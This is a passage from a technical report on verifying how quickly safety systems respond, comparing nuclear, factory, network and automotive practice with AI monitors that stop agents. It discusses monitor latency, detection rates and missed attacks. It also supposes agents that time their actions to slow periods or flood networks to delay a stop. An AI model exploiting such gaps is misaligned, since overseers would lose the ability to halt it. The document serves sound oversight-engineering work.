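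Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks’ One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, found that with a sample this small, the slowest of 59 runs tends to be well above the true 95th percentile, at about the 98th on average. An operator who finds this too strict can plan 93 runs and use the second slowest, which gives the same guarantee.

The operator has to decide the number of runs beforehand. A system that only just falls short of 95% still passes a set of 59 runs nearly 5% of the time. If its operator repeats the whole set after each failure, for up to ten sets in total, the chance of passing at least once rises to almost 40%.

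Running 2,995 checks of the automatic segments takes five minutes at a tenth of a second each, but the same number of one-hour staff drills would take 125 days without a break. An operator might therefore establish 99.9% for the automatic segments and 95% for the staff. The figure for the whole path is then 94.9%. Confidence in that figure is only 90%, because each of the two claims has up to a 5% chance of being wrong. Further runs of the automatic segments would hardly improve this result.

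Nuclear analysts apply the formula to computer simulations and draw the inputs at random, so their runs are independent by design. Tests on a live AI service don't have this built-in independence. Fifty-nine tests on one quiet afternoon share the same load, the same warm servers and the same person on call, so they may provide little more evidence than one test. Suppose the stop is too slow for two hours every night, while backups run. Those hours make up 8% of the day, so the claim that the stop is fast enough 95% of the time is false, yet all 59 afternoon runs would pass. If the testers instead spread the runs at random over the day and night, they would have only a 0.6% chance of missing the slow period completely.

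A provider may also update its serving software or move the monitor to different hardware partway through the test, in which case the earlier and later runs measure different systems. Testers can detect this only if they record the software version and hardware for every run.

An agent that can choose when to act is a more serious problem, because the formula applies to a run drawn at random. A model that has noticed the nightly backups may choose to act during them, and the operator would then need 59 runs from that slow period alone.

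### Looking for a true maximum

A percentile leaves some cases out, but a brake or an aircraft control needs to respond every time. Engineers therefore look for the *worst-case execution time*, the longest a program can take on given hardware.

Static analysis finds the longest time a program can take without running it. A tool goes through every path in the code, works out the most times each loop can repeat, and uses a model of the processor to find the longest time each instruction can take. If a loop runs at most 10 times at up to 3 milliseconds each, followed by a write of up to 5 milliseconds, the upper limit is 35 milliseconds, even if no test has taken longer than 20. Measurement-based analysis runs the program with many inputs, takes the longest time recorded, and usually adds a margin. It needs no model of the processor, but it can't rule out that an untested input would take longer.

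Neither method suits language-model monitors very well. These monitors usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), and *Exploiting Dependency and Parallelism* (2026) points out that timing analysis is more pessimistic because this hardware is a black box. An analyst who can't see how the chip orders its work has to assume an unfavourable order.

Sharing a GPU makes the times vary more. *DARIS* (2025), which presents a scheduler for neural networks, explains that running one network at a time keeps the times predictable but lowers throughput, while running several makes them compete and leads to overly conservative worst-case estimates. Its scheduler instead forecasts from the longest recent time, which gives a more optimistic estimate. This is reasonable where a late result is only a nuisance, but a safety limit also has to cover slow cases that haven't occurred recently.

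Servers also group requests into batches to use the hardware efficiently, so a record's wait time can depend on what other users send at the same moment.

The length of the output also affects response time, because a language model writes its answer one token at a time. *RealGuard* (2026) reports decisions in 27 to 57 milliseconds, depending on model size, for a monitor that keeps its reasoning internal. This is 12.6 to 15.7 times faster than GuardReasoner, a comparable monitor that writes its reasoning out. *Protect* (2025) avoids the delay by giving the verdict before the explanation, with a median time to the verdict of 65 milliseconds for text and 107 for images. An automatic stop can act on the verdict alone, but a person reviewing the case may need to wait for the explanation. Capping the output limits the number of tokens, but the time for each token still depends on the hardware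 and how busy it is.

Safety-related equipment has the same problem on a smaller scale. *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (2026) stresses that a network used for critical tasks must give correct answers on time. An international technical report suggests having several different networks vote to improve the answers, but the vote may then have to wait for the slowest network. *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices* (2026) treats stable output and reliable timing as independent properties and proposes measuring both before a device goes on sale. A monitor on an overloaded chip can keep giving correct verdicts too late, and an accuracy test would not detect the delay.

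*GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems* (2026) tries to make response times more consistent by keeping the whole processing loop on the GPU, and tests this while other work competes for the host computer. It reports *jitter*, the difference between the longest and shortest response times. When a measurement will be reused, low jitter can matter more than a low average, because a monitor that always takes 100 to 110 milliseconds is easier to plan with than one that averages 50 and sometimes takes 600.

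### What published timings cover

Developers of AI monitors mostly publish times in milliseconds, and often only averages, which can hide much slower responses. The security filter in *Gate AI* (2026) decides about 90% of requests in a first stage and sends the rest to a second. Its median time is 53 milliseconds, but the 95th percentile is 571. Few requests take close to the mean of 104, although *Gate AI* uses the mean to rank the filter ahead of its competitors. An attack disguised as ordinary work could well be among the 10% that need the second stage, so an operator should plan with the 95th percentile.

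A published response time is more useful alongside a time limit. *An Inline Control Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026) sets a limit of 150 milliseconds for a four-stage filter on roadside computers. The filter's 95th percentile was 118 milliseconds, which is encouraging but doesn't show whether the slowest 5% met the limit. In the same tests, the large models run centrally had 95th percentiles of more than four seconds, so the filter could not have waited for a response from one of them.

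| Source | Set-up | Typical time | Slowest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pal and colleagues | one accelerator, inputs capped at 4,096 tokens, no network time | | 104.15 ms (99th percentile, 50 requests a second) |
| *Reflex-Guard* | whole filter, version described above | 40.85 ms (median) | 325.80 ms (99th percentile) |
| *Gate AI* | whole requests simulated from separate stage timings; warm servers, no sudden queues | 53 ms (median) | 685 ms (99.9th percentile) |
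| *An Inline Control Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* | four stages on roadside computers | | 118 ms (95th percentile) |

The rows aren't a ranking, because the set-ups and percentiles differ. Even similar detectors can have very different figures if timing starts at different points. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) tests a detector that reads a model's internal activity. The detector adds 4 milliseconds if the model is already processing the text, and takes 26 milliseconds if it has to run separately. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) reports 45 to 90 milliseconds for detectors of this type, apparently including the time the monitored model needs to read the prompt. It reports 200 to 600 milliseconds for monitors that write out an answer.

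These figures cover only the scoring segment or a check before an action, not a person's judgement or the stop itself. The slowest request in the *Gate AI* results took 0.7 seconds, about a thousandth of a 12-minute response, so a faster filter would make little difference to the customer-service agent. Speed matters much more when every action has to wait for approval, or when the time limit is a fraction of a second, as in driving.

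### Attacks the monitor misses

Late catches can also go unnoticed in detection results. *DreamGuard* (2026) counts an unsafe run as caught if the monitor intervenes at least once before the run ends, and separately reports the average time per check. Suppose an agent deletes the only backups at step 3 of 20, and the monitor intervenes at step 19 after a 50-millisecond check. The run would count as a catch with a latency of 50 milliseconds, although the backups had been gone for 16 steps.

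Since a missed attack has no finite response time, the testers must not leave it out, or enter the length of the test as if the stop had come at the end. Every claim about response time has to state the detection rate it assumes, because:

share of bad acts stopped in time = detection rate × share of detected acts stopped in time

Suppose the testers stage 200 bad acts. The monitor detects 180, and all 180 end within 12 minutes. The operator can claim with 95% confidence that at least 98% of detected acts end within 12 minutes. But only 90% of all the staged acts ended within that time, and allowing for chance, the true share could be as low as 86%. A faster shutdown mechanism can't raise that share above the detection rate.

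The operator can also count a miss as a run that never ends. If 59 staged acts all end within 12 minutes, the 95/95 bound then covers detection as well as speed, at least for acts like those tested. If there is a single miss among the 59, the test does not establish a bound.

In a monitor with several stages, the detection rates multiply. If the first stage flags 91% of attacks and a later filter keeps 90% of those, only 82% reach a person. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report gives detection rates of 91% to 100% for one stage of the company's monitoring, on small sets of mostly synthetic attacks. These rates are far better than the result of the 40-attack test that Axios describes, and a different choice of attacks may explain part of the gap. *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the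 same monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the testers had generated them.

The measured detection rate also depends on the harmless examples in the test. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* tests the safety classifier ShieldGemma at a threshold that allows false alarms on 1% of harmless prompts. ShieldGemma caught 80% to 95% of harmful prompts when the harmless ones were ordinary requests, but only 15% to 31% when the harmless ones resembled dangerous requests. Harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones get high scores, so the threshold has to rise to keep false alarms at 1%, and most harmful prompts then fall below it. An operator whose agents do security research, for example, would need to measure the detection rate using harmless examples from that research, because a threshold that works for a customer-service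 agent could produce more false alarms than the staff can handle.

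## Using approved evidence instead of measurement: the nuclear rule

Operators of nuclear reactors have to show regularly that their protection systems respond as fast as the accident analysis assumes. Since the 1990s, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has let them replace some response-time measurements with other evidence. They still have to "verify" the whole response time, but they no longer have to measure every part of it.

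The NRC approved the latest version of the rule, TSTF-569, in August 2019. The Technical Specifications Task Force, an industry group, wrote it as a *traveler*, a standard change to licence text that many plants can adopt. The NRC's *Final Safety Evaluation by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation* sets out what the NRC accepted and on what conditions.

### What the definition allows

A reactor trip is a fast shutdown. In pressurised-water reactors designed by Westinghouse, electromagnets called stationary grippers hold the control rods above the core. When the gripper coils lose power, the rods drop into the core and stop the chain reaction. The licence text defines the trip's response time as the interval from when the monitored quantity passes its setpoint at the sensor until the gripper coils lose voltage. For reactors designed by Combustion Engineering, the interval ends when the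 rod drives lose power.

The rods have not yet fallen at that moment, so stopping the timing there is safe only because the accident analysis also allows for the time until they are fully inserted. OpenAI's 35-second figure also leaves out the last part of the response, but no published figure covers that part. For a reactor's emergency pumps and valves, the response time runs until the equipment can do its job, including the time a diesel generator needs to start.

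An operator can establish the response time in three ways:

- Measure it, in one test or in sequential or overlapping steps that together cover the whole interval.
- Use components and a verification method that the NRC has already approved.
- Evaluate a component with an approved method, without asking the NRC to approve the component itself. TSTF-569 added this option.

A 1996 traveler, *Revise Bases for SRs 3.3.1.16 and 3.3.2.10*, added the option of using approved components to the definitions for Westinghouse plants. This worked well while plants kept the same equipment, but sensors wear out, manufacturers stop making them, and the replacement for an analogue pressure sensor may contain a microprocessor. Every new model then needed its own NRC approval. Operators can therefore end up returning to the regulator, as the Palo Verde plant in Arizona shows. Arizona Public Service's *License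 Amendment Request Technical Specification 1.1, Definitions* asked for permission to use either a measured time or a value from other evidence for its listed pressure sensors, and the NRC issued the change as *Palo Verde, Amendment No. 135* (2001). By January 2019, the company was corresponding with the NRC about another amendment on timing its pressure sensors.

Under TSTF-569, the NRC approves the method once, and the plant applies it to each new component. This saves time, but the NRC no longer checks the plant's reasoning before the component goes into service.

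### More than 4,200 tests without a failure

The industry wanted to stop timing pressure sensors in particular. Plants usually test a protection channel, the chain from one sensor to the device it triggers, in two or more overlapping steps. The sensor step needs special equipment and often an outside contractor. *Revise Response Time Testing Definition* (Technical Specifications Task Force, 2017), the first draft of TSTF-569, describes evidence that the sensor tests add little.

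Most of it comes from NP-7243, a report that the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the US power industry's research body, published in 1991 and revised in 1994. EPRI collected more than 4,200 response time measurements from 39 nuclear plants, covering over 2,100 pressure sensors and switches. None had failed a response time test. Plants had replaced several sensors that failed in other ways. Some of these may also have become slower, but routine checks, not response time tests, had revealed every failure.

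EPRI also did a *failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA) on 17 types of sensor. An FMEA lists how each part can fail, the effects of each failure, and how it can be detected. EPRI found that most failures that slow a sensor also make its reading wrong, so checking the reading would find them.

The 4,200 passes are strong evidence that slow sensors are rare. If the tests were independent, we could be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,400 fails. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that because many of the measurements came from the same sensors and plants.

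But the passes can't show that another check would catch a slow sensor, because no sensor in the database had failed for being too slow. That claim depends on the FMEA and on the few sensors that failed in other ways. A sensor could also slow down a good deal and still pass the tests. NRC's *Review of Westinghouse Electric Corporation Topical Report WCAP-13632, Revision 2* (1995) points out that they showed whether the whole channel met its limit, not whether the sensor met its own design value.

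The owners of Combustion Engineering plants later looked at about 1,400 of their own data points from eleven reactors and found no response time failures either. Their report, NPSD-1167, relied mainly on EPRI's analysis. EPRI had not studied two of the report's seven sensor types, so the owners had to show that EPRI's FMEAs also applied to those two.

### The condition in IEEE 338

The legal basis for dropping a response-time test predates this evidence. Under IEEE 338, the electrical engineers' standard for routine testing of nuclear safety systems, a plant may verify response time through functional tests, calibration or other checks if it can show that any slowdown beyond the acceptable limit is "accompanied by changes in performance characteristics" that routine tests detect. The standard has included this condition since at least its 1977 edition.

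So besides the component being reliable, any fault that makes it too slow has to cause another visible problem, and somebody has to check for that problem regularly.

Plants rely mostly on two routine checks for this. In a *channel check*, staff compare sensors that measure the same quantity and look for any that disagree with the others. In a *calibration*, a technician applies known pressures and compares them with the sensor's readings. Plants do both more often than they time the sensors, so if a fault affects the reading, staff may discover it sooner than they would with a response time test.

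Calibration has an obvious weakness. If the technician applies a steady pressure and waits for the reading to settle, a sensor that is accurate but slow passes. EPRI's analysis turned up three faults of roughly this kind, and the NRC attached a condition for each when it approved the Westinghouse owners' report WCAP-13632 in 1995:

| Fault | Why calibration can miss it | What the NRC required |
|---|---|---|
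| Oil slowly leaks out of a Rosemount pressure sensor during operation | The sensor can slow down before its reading changes | Track the sensor's drift over time, or calibrate with a sudden or fast pressure change while watching input and output together |
| Someone sets the damping wrong (an adjustment that smooths the signal) | The reading stays correct | Make sure the setting is right and cannot change by accident, or time the sensor after every calibration |
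| A thin fluid-filled tube in the sensor gets crimped | Some calibrations leave out the tube | Time the sensor after installation and after any work that could damage the tube |

The damping fault is the most instructive because the routine calibration that is supposed to reveal a slow sensor can make the sensor slow. A technician might adjust the sensor, leave the damping too high, confirm that the reading is right and sign the form. An AI monitor may have similar settings, such as how long it waits to collect requests into a batch, that delay every verdict without changing any of them.

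The scope of an exception can grow, as it did with the oil leak. EPRI recommended drift tracking in line with an NRC bulletin about certain Rosemount models made before 11 July 1989. The NRC concluded that the leak was credible in all the Rosemount models on the list, including newer ones, and extended the condition to them.

A clog in the sensing line, the pipe that carries pressure to the sensor, can also slow the response. According to Nuclear Plant Journal (2019), the effect of sensing lines cannot be measured until a plant is running. Engineers then use the natural fluctuations of the process as a test signal to time the sensor and its sensing line together. A manufacturer's bench test of the sensor doesn't include the sensing line.

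### Methodology 1: pressure sensors

TSTF-569 contains two methods. Methodology 1 covers pressure sensors in Westinghouse and Combustion Engineering plants. For example, a plant might want to replace an old analogue sensor with a new digital one.

The plant first collects any existing response time measurements for the new sensor model. None of them should show a response time failure. If plants have replaced failed sensors of this model, the records should show that a channel check or another routine test found the fault.

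It then carries out an FMEA on the new sensor. The analysis should show that any failure that could slow the sensor would also change its output, so that another required test would reveal the failure. For example, a leaking seal might slow the sensor and also make it read low, in which case calibration would find the problem. A wrong damping value in the sensor's software might slow the sensor but leave the reading correct, so calibration would miss it.

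That second failure is an exception, and the plant has to write down a specific remedy for each exception. The plant could lock the damping value with a password and have a second person confirm it after each calibration.

Finally, the plant performs a *similarity analysis*. It compares the design and function of the new sensor's main components with those of sensors that earlier reports evaluated. If the new sensor differs too much, the plant needs an FMEA or further test data to show that wear would not slow the sensor significantly, or that another routine test would detect the slowdown.

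The Westinghouse owners had already worked this way in the 1990s. EPRI had analysed 12 of the 24 entries on their list. For the other 12, the owners compared each sensor with those EPRI had studied, and used an FMEA or circuit tests where the similarity was too weak. Some comparisons look easy, such as the Barton 763A with the Barton 763. Others must have taken more work, because the owners wanted to include three Veritrak sensors and EPRI's list for Westinghouse plants had none. The manufacturers reviewed and approved the analyses.

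Repeating such comparisons is risky. If sensor B is accepted because it resembles A, and C because it resembles B, small differences can add up until C has little in common with the sensor originally studied. Methodology 1 limits this by allowing comparisons only with the sensors in three reports, one from EPRI and one from each of the two owners' groups. A plant therefore can't use last year's replacement as the reference for this year's, and a new sensor is at most two comparisons away from EPRI's analysis.

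Methodology 1 has a weakness with new device models, which is where operators most need it. It requires response time data only if the data are available, and a new model may have none. Operators must then rely entirely on the FMEA and the similarity analysis, both of which depend on engineers thinking of every way an unfamiliar device could slow down.

### Methodology 2: the electronics

Circuit boards, logic and relays connect the sensor to the equipment that acts on its signal. TSTF-569 calls these *protection channels*, and Methodology 2 covers them in Westinghouse plants.

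The plant first identifies the modules that take part in the protective function. It can leave out those used only for testing or for communicating with other systems. An FMEA of the rest then identifies the parts that affect response time, how each part's failure or degradation would change it, and whether a calibration would detect the problem. It also identifies parts that affect the calibration but not the response time.

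If a part might slow the channel, the plant can damage it on purpose and measure the effect. In an invented example, a circuit board passes on a signal in 20 milliseconds. Engineers replace one of its capacitors with a badly worn one, and the delay rises to 60 milliseconds. They then calibrate the board and find a reading error of 3%, above the plant's limit of 0.5%. Routine calibration would therefore reveal a capacitor this worn. If the reading had stayed correct at 60 milliseconds, calibration could not replace a response time test for this part. The method also calls for testing a simulated channel from input to output with the worn part in place, to measure the change in total response time.

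Testing a deliberately damaged part is very useful because researchers don't have to wait for a rare failure. EPRI's 4,200 measurements included no slow sensors, so they could not show whether calibration works. A test on a damaged part shows directly whether the slowdown and the wrong reading occur together.

Alternatively, the plant can take a *bounding response time* from the component's design specification. This is a value that the component has been shown never to exceed under stated conditions. The FMEA must show that no degradation could push the delay past this value without a routine test revealing it. The bound therefore holds only while the plant keeps running those tests and acting on the results.

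The Westinghouse owners developed both approaches in an earlier report, WCAP-14036, which the NRC approved in October 1998. According to the Technical Specifications Task Force, the owners tested circuit boards only from two older systems, the 7100 and the 7300, and used bounding times for the rest. They justified these bounds partly on the grounds that they were small compared with the limit for the whole channel. This argument is sensible for very small times, where even a large percentage error hardly affects the total, but it would be a poor one for a component that takes up half the limit.

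### Where the numbers come from

If nobody measures a sensor's response time, the plant still needs a number to put in the sum. This is its *allocated response time*, a value assigned from records, vendor data or analysis instead of a new measurement. WCAP-13632 gives three sources:

1. records of earlier response time tests that the sensor passed
2. measurements made in the plant, elsewhere on site or by the vendor
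3. the vendor's engineering specifications

A plant may choose any option on the list, but the values generally get more conservative further down. If neither the manufacturer nor Westinghouse supplies a specification, the plant should use the most conservative value from its records.

For Combustion Engineering plants, the NRC required any allocated time based on earlier test results to be a 95/95 bound for the sensors it covers. The Westinghouse method, WCAP-13632, had no such requirement. When the NRC asked the reactor operator NNECO which statistical analysis supported its allocated times, NNECO answered that the method did not use any.

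The difference matters most when there are few records. A plant with at least 59 independent results meets the statistical standard by using the slowest. With only ten results, the slowest gives 40% confidence instead of 95%. Even a proper 95/95 bound allows one sensor in 20 to be slower than its allocated time, which is acceptable only if the total response time has some margin or another channel can do the job. The NRC expects anyone who uses statistics under TSTF-569 to have an adequate technical basis and use an approved method.

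Here is how the parts fit together, with invented figures for a trip that must happen within 1.00 second:

| Part of the channel | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure sensor | 0.40 s | allocated, from earlier tests |
| Signal electronics | 0.10 s | bounding, from the design specification |
| Trip logic | 0.02 s | bounding, from the design specification |
| Breakers, until the gripper coils lose voltage | 0.15 s | measured this year |
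| Total | 0.67 s | |

The trip has a margin of 0.33 seconds. Suppose the plant then buys a new type of sensor, and the vendor specifies only that it responds within 0.80 seconds. The total rises to 1.07 seconds, so the channel fails the calculation even though the sensor may be fast enough. If the vendor then tests this sensor and measures 0.35 seconds, the total falls to 0.62 seconds. A cautious allocated value saves work when the limit is generous, but when the limit is tight, a measurement may be the only way to show that the channel is fast enough.

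The sum can also miss a sensor that has slowed down. If a technician misadjusts the damping on the original sensor so that it takes 0.90 seconds, the real response time is 1.17 seconds, which is too slow. The sum still comes to 0.67 seconds because the allocated value hasn't changed. The condition in IEEE 338 is therefore essential, because an allocated time is reliable only if a check would reveal when it is no longer true.

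The Westinghouse owners examined what would happen if a slowdown went unnoticed. They multiplied the time allowances for the sensor, signal electronics and logic by five and combined them with a root-mean-square calculation. Every reactor trip function stayed within its limit. This is reassuring, although adding the increased times would have given higher totals. The NRC reported the exercise in 1995 but noted that it was not part of the justification for dropping the tests.

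Allocated times also don't remove the need for a first measurement. The 1995 approval required a response time test of each new or refurbished sensor before installation. McCool (2020), in *Supplement to License Amendment Request (LAR) 20-001*, describes similar wording for the Comanche Peak plant in Texas. The plant must verify allocated times before it puts a component into service, and again after maintenance that could slow the component. Replacing the sensing assembly counts as such maintenance, but ordinary electrical repairs generally don't, as long as the new parts are of the same type and value as the old ones.

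Comanche Peak's text also exempts neutron detectors from response time testing, but for a different reason. The plant doesn't test them because a suitable signal is difficult to produce, and it accepts this because the physical principle they work on makes their response practically instantaneous. This argument needs no test records or calibration, but very few components are simple enough for it.

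### The limits the regulator set

The NRC had approved less than the industry claimed. TSTF-569 referred to components and a methodology that the NRC had "previously reviewed and approved". The NRC objected that it had approved reports about particular equipment, not a general method for analysing response times. It had never approved the method in EPRI's report either, although it accepted the report as part of the technical basis for TSTF-569. The only method it has approved for general use is in the attachment to TSTF-569.

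Even the scope of an old approval can become unclear. The NRC's 2019 evaluation describes the WCAP-13632 approval as covering 12 transmitters in total, but the 1995 approval letter lists 24 entries. Twelve is the number the owners had added to EPRI's list. A plant relying on the later summary could conclude that half of its approved sensors were not approved. Anyone who reuses an approval should keep the original list of what it covers.

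Both methods are also limited to certain equipment. Methodology 1 applies to pressure sensors but not, for example, temperature sensors. Methodology 2 applies to six named Westinghouse systems. Combustion Engineering plants cannot use it because their owners never sought approval to drop response time tests of the electronics. For any component the methods don't cover, a plant needs another method and a new approval.

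Microprocessors complicate the FMEA. An analogue part usually has a limited number of ways to fail, but a processor can keep working and run more slowly. The NRC calls such faults *non-specific failures* and wants plants to include them in the analysis. It also wants the FMEA to document which of a component's self-tests would detect a fault that affects timing. A self-test that checks whether the processor is running and its memory is intact might not detect that each calculation takes twice as long.

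The similarity analysis may also fail for new technology. The NRC considers TSTF-569 suitable for the microprocessors and programmable chips commonly used in 2019. If a future sensor measures pressure or processes its data in a substantially different way, comparing it with older sensors may reveal little, and the plant may have to add evaluation criteria for that design. The NRC did not say exactly how different a sensor has to be. The plant decides this itself, although it benefits from concluding that the old method still applies.

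The case for no longer timing sensors relied partly on channel checks to find the faulty ones, and newer protection systems may make that case harder to defend. Westinghouse (2023) prepared analyses for eliminating channel checks and several other routine tests along with response time tests. If a plant drops both response time tests and channel checks, something else has to detect a slow component, most likely the system's own self-tests. Those self-tests then need the same scrutiny that calibration received in the 1990s.

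Under TSTF-569, plants may stop periodically measuring the response times of selected sensors and electronics, but they still have to test the rest of the channel and verify the total response time. In the invented trip above, the plant would still measure the breakers, which are mechanical and can stick as they age.

### Boiling-water reactors, and who uses the 2019 rule

TSTF-569 changes the standard licence text only for the two pressurised-water designs. The industry made its case for boiling-water reactors, where water turns to steam inside the reactor vessel, in a separate report, NEDO-32291. A catalogue entry the NRC released in 2024, *Forwards revised Licensing topical rept NEDO-32291*, records that the industry revised the report in response to the NRC's questions. The report was meant to show that eliminating selected response time tests had no safety significance.

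To show that a slowdown has no safety significance, engineers have to work out what would happen in the plant if the equipment responded late. IEEE 338 instead requires them to show that someone would notice the slowdown. The Westinghouse owners' fivefold calculation addressed the consequences of a delay, but the NRC based its approval on detection. It is best to have both arguments, because a plant with a large margin can survive a fault that its calibrations miss.

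Plants have to apply before they can use TSTF-569. To make this easier, the NRC published an eight-page model evaluation with its approval (NRC, *Final Safety Evaluations of Traveler TSTF-569, Revision 2*, 2019). Comanche Peak applied in July 2020 and planned to introduce the change within 60 days of approval. Callaway, a Westinghouse plant in Missouri, applied four years later (NRC, *Callaway, Unit 1, Application to Revise Technical Specifications to Adopt TSTF-569*, 2024). These applications show that plants still find the rule worth having, but not how many have adopted it.

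They can't show whether it has caused problems either, because a plant applies before it replaces anything under the new rule. Evidence of problems would have to come later, from calibration records, failure reports and any response time tests that plants still run. Even a clean record could be misleading, because once a plant stops timing a sensor, a slowdown that leaves the reading correct may not appear in any of its records until the sensor responds too late in an emergency.

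## Relying on certified components: machinery, process plants, cars, aircraft and railways

Factories, carmakers, aircraft builders and railways often buy a part that someone else has tested and put it into an installation the part's maker has never seen. The maker declares a response time, and the installer adds it to the times of the other parts. This declared time is an allocated response time, like the ones nuclear plants take from vendor data. In all of these industries, the installer must still test the parts of the path that depend on the installation.

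### Declared times in factories and process plants

IEC 61508, the general standard for electrical and electronic safety equipment, uses the term *compliant item* for a part whose supplier claims that it meets the standard. The supplier has to provide a safety manual that states what the part does, how often it fails and under which conditions the claims hold. OPC Foundation's *Safety manual* applies this duty to equipment that uses the foundation's protocol for safety messages. The manual has to explain how the buyer can calculate the response time. It also has to explain how to verify the cabling and network addresses, because a declared time doesn't apply if the cable leads to the wrong sensor. The end user or the machine builder is responsible for this verification.

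Suppose the press that took 0.2 seconds to stop has a light curtain with a declared response time of 15 milliseconds and a safety relay with a declared response time of 20. The press itself needs the remaining 165 milliseconds. The makers of the curtain and the relay can't know this figure, because it depends on the press's brake, its speed and the weight of the tool.

A technician therefore measures the stopping time on the finished machine. They attach a motion sensor to the moving part, trigger a stop and record how long the part takes to stop moving. They repeat this several times at the point in the stroke where stopping takes longest, and use the longest time. For mechanical presses, US workplace rules specify a crankshaft position of about 90 degrees, where the press is moving close to its top speed.

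If the technician triggers the stop by interrupting the light curtain, the test also checks the declared times. A result of 230 milliseconds instead of 200 would mean that a component in the path is slower than declared, or that somebody left one out of the sum. At a hand speed of 2,000 mm per second, those 30 milliseconds would put the curtain 60 mm too close to the hazard.

In process plants, Siemens' *Configuring the safety program* tells engineers to always plan with the maximum response time. The valve is usually the hardest part to plan for. Its supplier may have timed it on a bench, clean and with a full supply of compressed air, while the installed valve has to close against the pressure in the pipe. Kenexis argues that each component's data sheet should list its response time. That makes it easier to compare the supplier's figure with the installed valve's response time.

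### Adding up the times in a safety network

Many machines send their stop signals over a network that also carries ordinary traffic. Devices that run PROFIsafe, a widely used protocol for such signals, have *watchdogs*, timers that put the equipment into a safe state if no valid message arrives in time. The protocol does not rely on the network's speed or its ability to detect errors.

PROFIBUS & PROFINET International's *PROFIsafe System Description* (2016) explains how to calculate the response time from the safety input to the safety output:

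response time = sum of the worst-case delays + largest watchdog margin

A part's worst-case delay is the longest it takes to respond when it works properly. If the part fails just as the stop signal reaches it, nothing happens until its watchdog times out. The part's watchdog margin is its watchdog time minus its worst-case delay. The formula includes only the largest margin because it assumes that no more than one part fails at a time.

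ABB's *Safety function response time* works this out for the company's AC500-S safety controller. The first column below is for a system without PROFINET, an industrial version of Ethernet, and the second for a system with it:

| Part of the path | Without PROFINET | With PROFINET |
|---|---|---|
| Input module | 14.5 ms | 14.5 ms |
| Message to the controller | 10 ms | 15 ms |
| Controller | 6 ms | 6 ms |
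| Message to the output module | 10 ms | 15 ms |
| Output module | 8 ms | 8 ms |
| Largest watchdog margin | 10 ms | 15 ms |
| Total | 58.5 ms | 73.5 ms |

The watchdog for each message is set to 20 milliseconds in the first system and 30 in the second. ABB counts half of each setting as the worst-case delay and the other half as margin.

These totals don't cover the whole path. Schneider Electric's *Safety Response Time for SLCv2*, which describes a similar calculation, notes that the sensor's processing time and the machine's stopping time must be added. If the press used the first network instead of its relay, its response time would be 15 + 58.5 + 165 = 238.5 milliseconds. The curtain would have to stand at least 477 mm away, compared with 400 mm with the relay.

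Some of the figures in the calculation also have to be measured on site. ABB recommends recording message times in the actual configuration and setting the watchdog time about 30% above the slowest one. A slowest message of 15 milliseconds would give a watchdog time of about 20 milliseconds. PS-cE (2024) quotes a recommendation from the PROFIsafe profile in an industry forum post, *Why Should the Watchdog Time (F_WD_Time) Not Be More Than 130%*, that the watchdog time should not exceed the summed delays by more than 30%. A longer watchdog time would avoid more false alarms but lengthen the response time.

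As with the AI monitors discussed earlier, the slowest message in a test may not be the slowest possible. But here the watchdog enforces the limit, so if a message takes 25 milliseconds, the machine stops unnecessarily rather than too late. This is a big advantage over a measured maximum that nothing enforces. The watchdog doesn't cover every segment, though, so a worn brake can still make the press stop too late.

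Small changes can make the calculated response time wrong even when every device is certified. In ABB's example, an output that carries 500 milliamps instead of 5 can take 3 milliseconds longer to switch. High-priority tasks on the non-safety controller can also delay the safety messages. Schneider Electric's *Calculating the Safety Response Time* lists maximum times of about one millisecond for most of its output modules, but 50 milliseconds for one with a built-in relay. Replacing a fast module with the relay module adds about 49 milliseconds, during which a hand can move nearly 100 mm.

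Schneider Electric's calculation also depends on how many lost packets the user chooses to tolerate:

response time = 2 × processing time + 2 × transfer time × (tolerated lost packets + 1)

In an invented example with a processing time of 5 milliseconds and a transfer time of 20 milliseconds, the total is 50 milliseconds if the system tolerates no lost packets and 90 if it tolerates one. A technician might raise this tolerance to stop a machine from halting so often, without realising that the light curtain now has to be farther from the machine.

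The assumption that only one part fails at a time is reasonable for random faults. It's less safe for an AI agent, which could flood a network and delay both the message to the monitor and the stop order at once. Counting both watchdog margins would raise ABB's first total from 58.5 to 68.5 milliseconds. Phoenix Contact's *Safety Function Response Time (SFRT)*, written for a different protocol, adds the full watchdog times for the input and output sides. An operator who expects deliberate interference should also count both in full.

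### Cars: parts designed for a vehicle nobody has chosen yet

The supplier of a motor-control chip may not know which car the chip will go into. ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard, lets the supplier develop it as a *safety element out of context*. The supplier assumes a set of safety requirements and conditions of use, documents them and develops the chip to meet them. The carmaker then has to check that each assumption is true of its car.

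The car in the earlier example, which pulled away at 2 metres per second squared towards a pedestrian one metre ahead, had a limit of one second. Suppose the chip's supplier assumed the same limit. The chip tests itself every 0.3 seconds and needs up to another 0.3 seconds to cut the power, so it responds within 0.6 seconds.

A carmaker then installs the chip in a sports car that accelerates at 8 metres per second squared. This car reaches the pedestrian in half a second, so the response comes a tenth of a second too late. Because the chip works as declared, the carmaker would find the problem only by comparing the chip's response time with the new car's limit, not by repeating the supplier's tests.

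The carmaker has to resolve the mismatch, for example by limiting the car's acceleration from standstill or by asking the supplier to run the chip's self-test every 0.1 seconds, which would reduce the response time to 0.4 seconds. It also has to check assumptions about other parts. For instance, the chip may only report a fault and rely on a separate switch to cut the power. Engineers test this in the finished car by injecting a fault and measuring how long the car takes to reach a safe state.

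The seller of a monitor for AI agents is in much the same position as the chip's supplier. A declared response time of two seconds may hold only if records arrive promptly, no more than a certain number arrive at once, and the customer has connected the alert to something that can stop the agent. The customer can't check these conditions unless the seller writes them down.

### Aircraft: accepted software on a new computer

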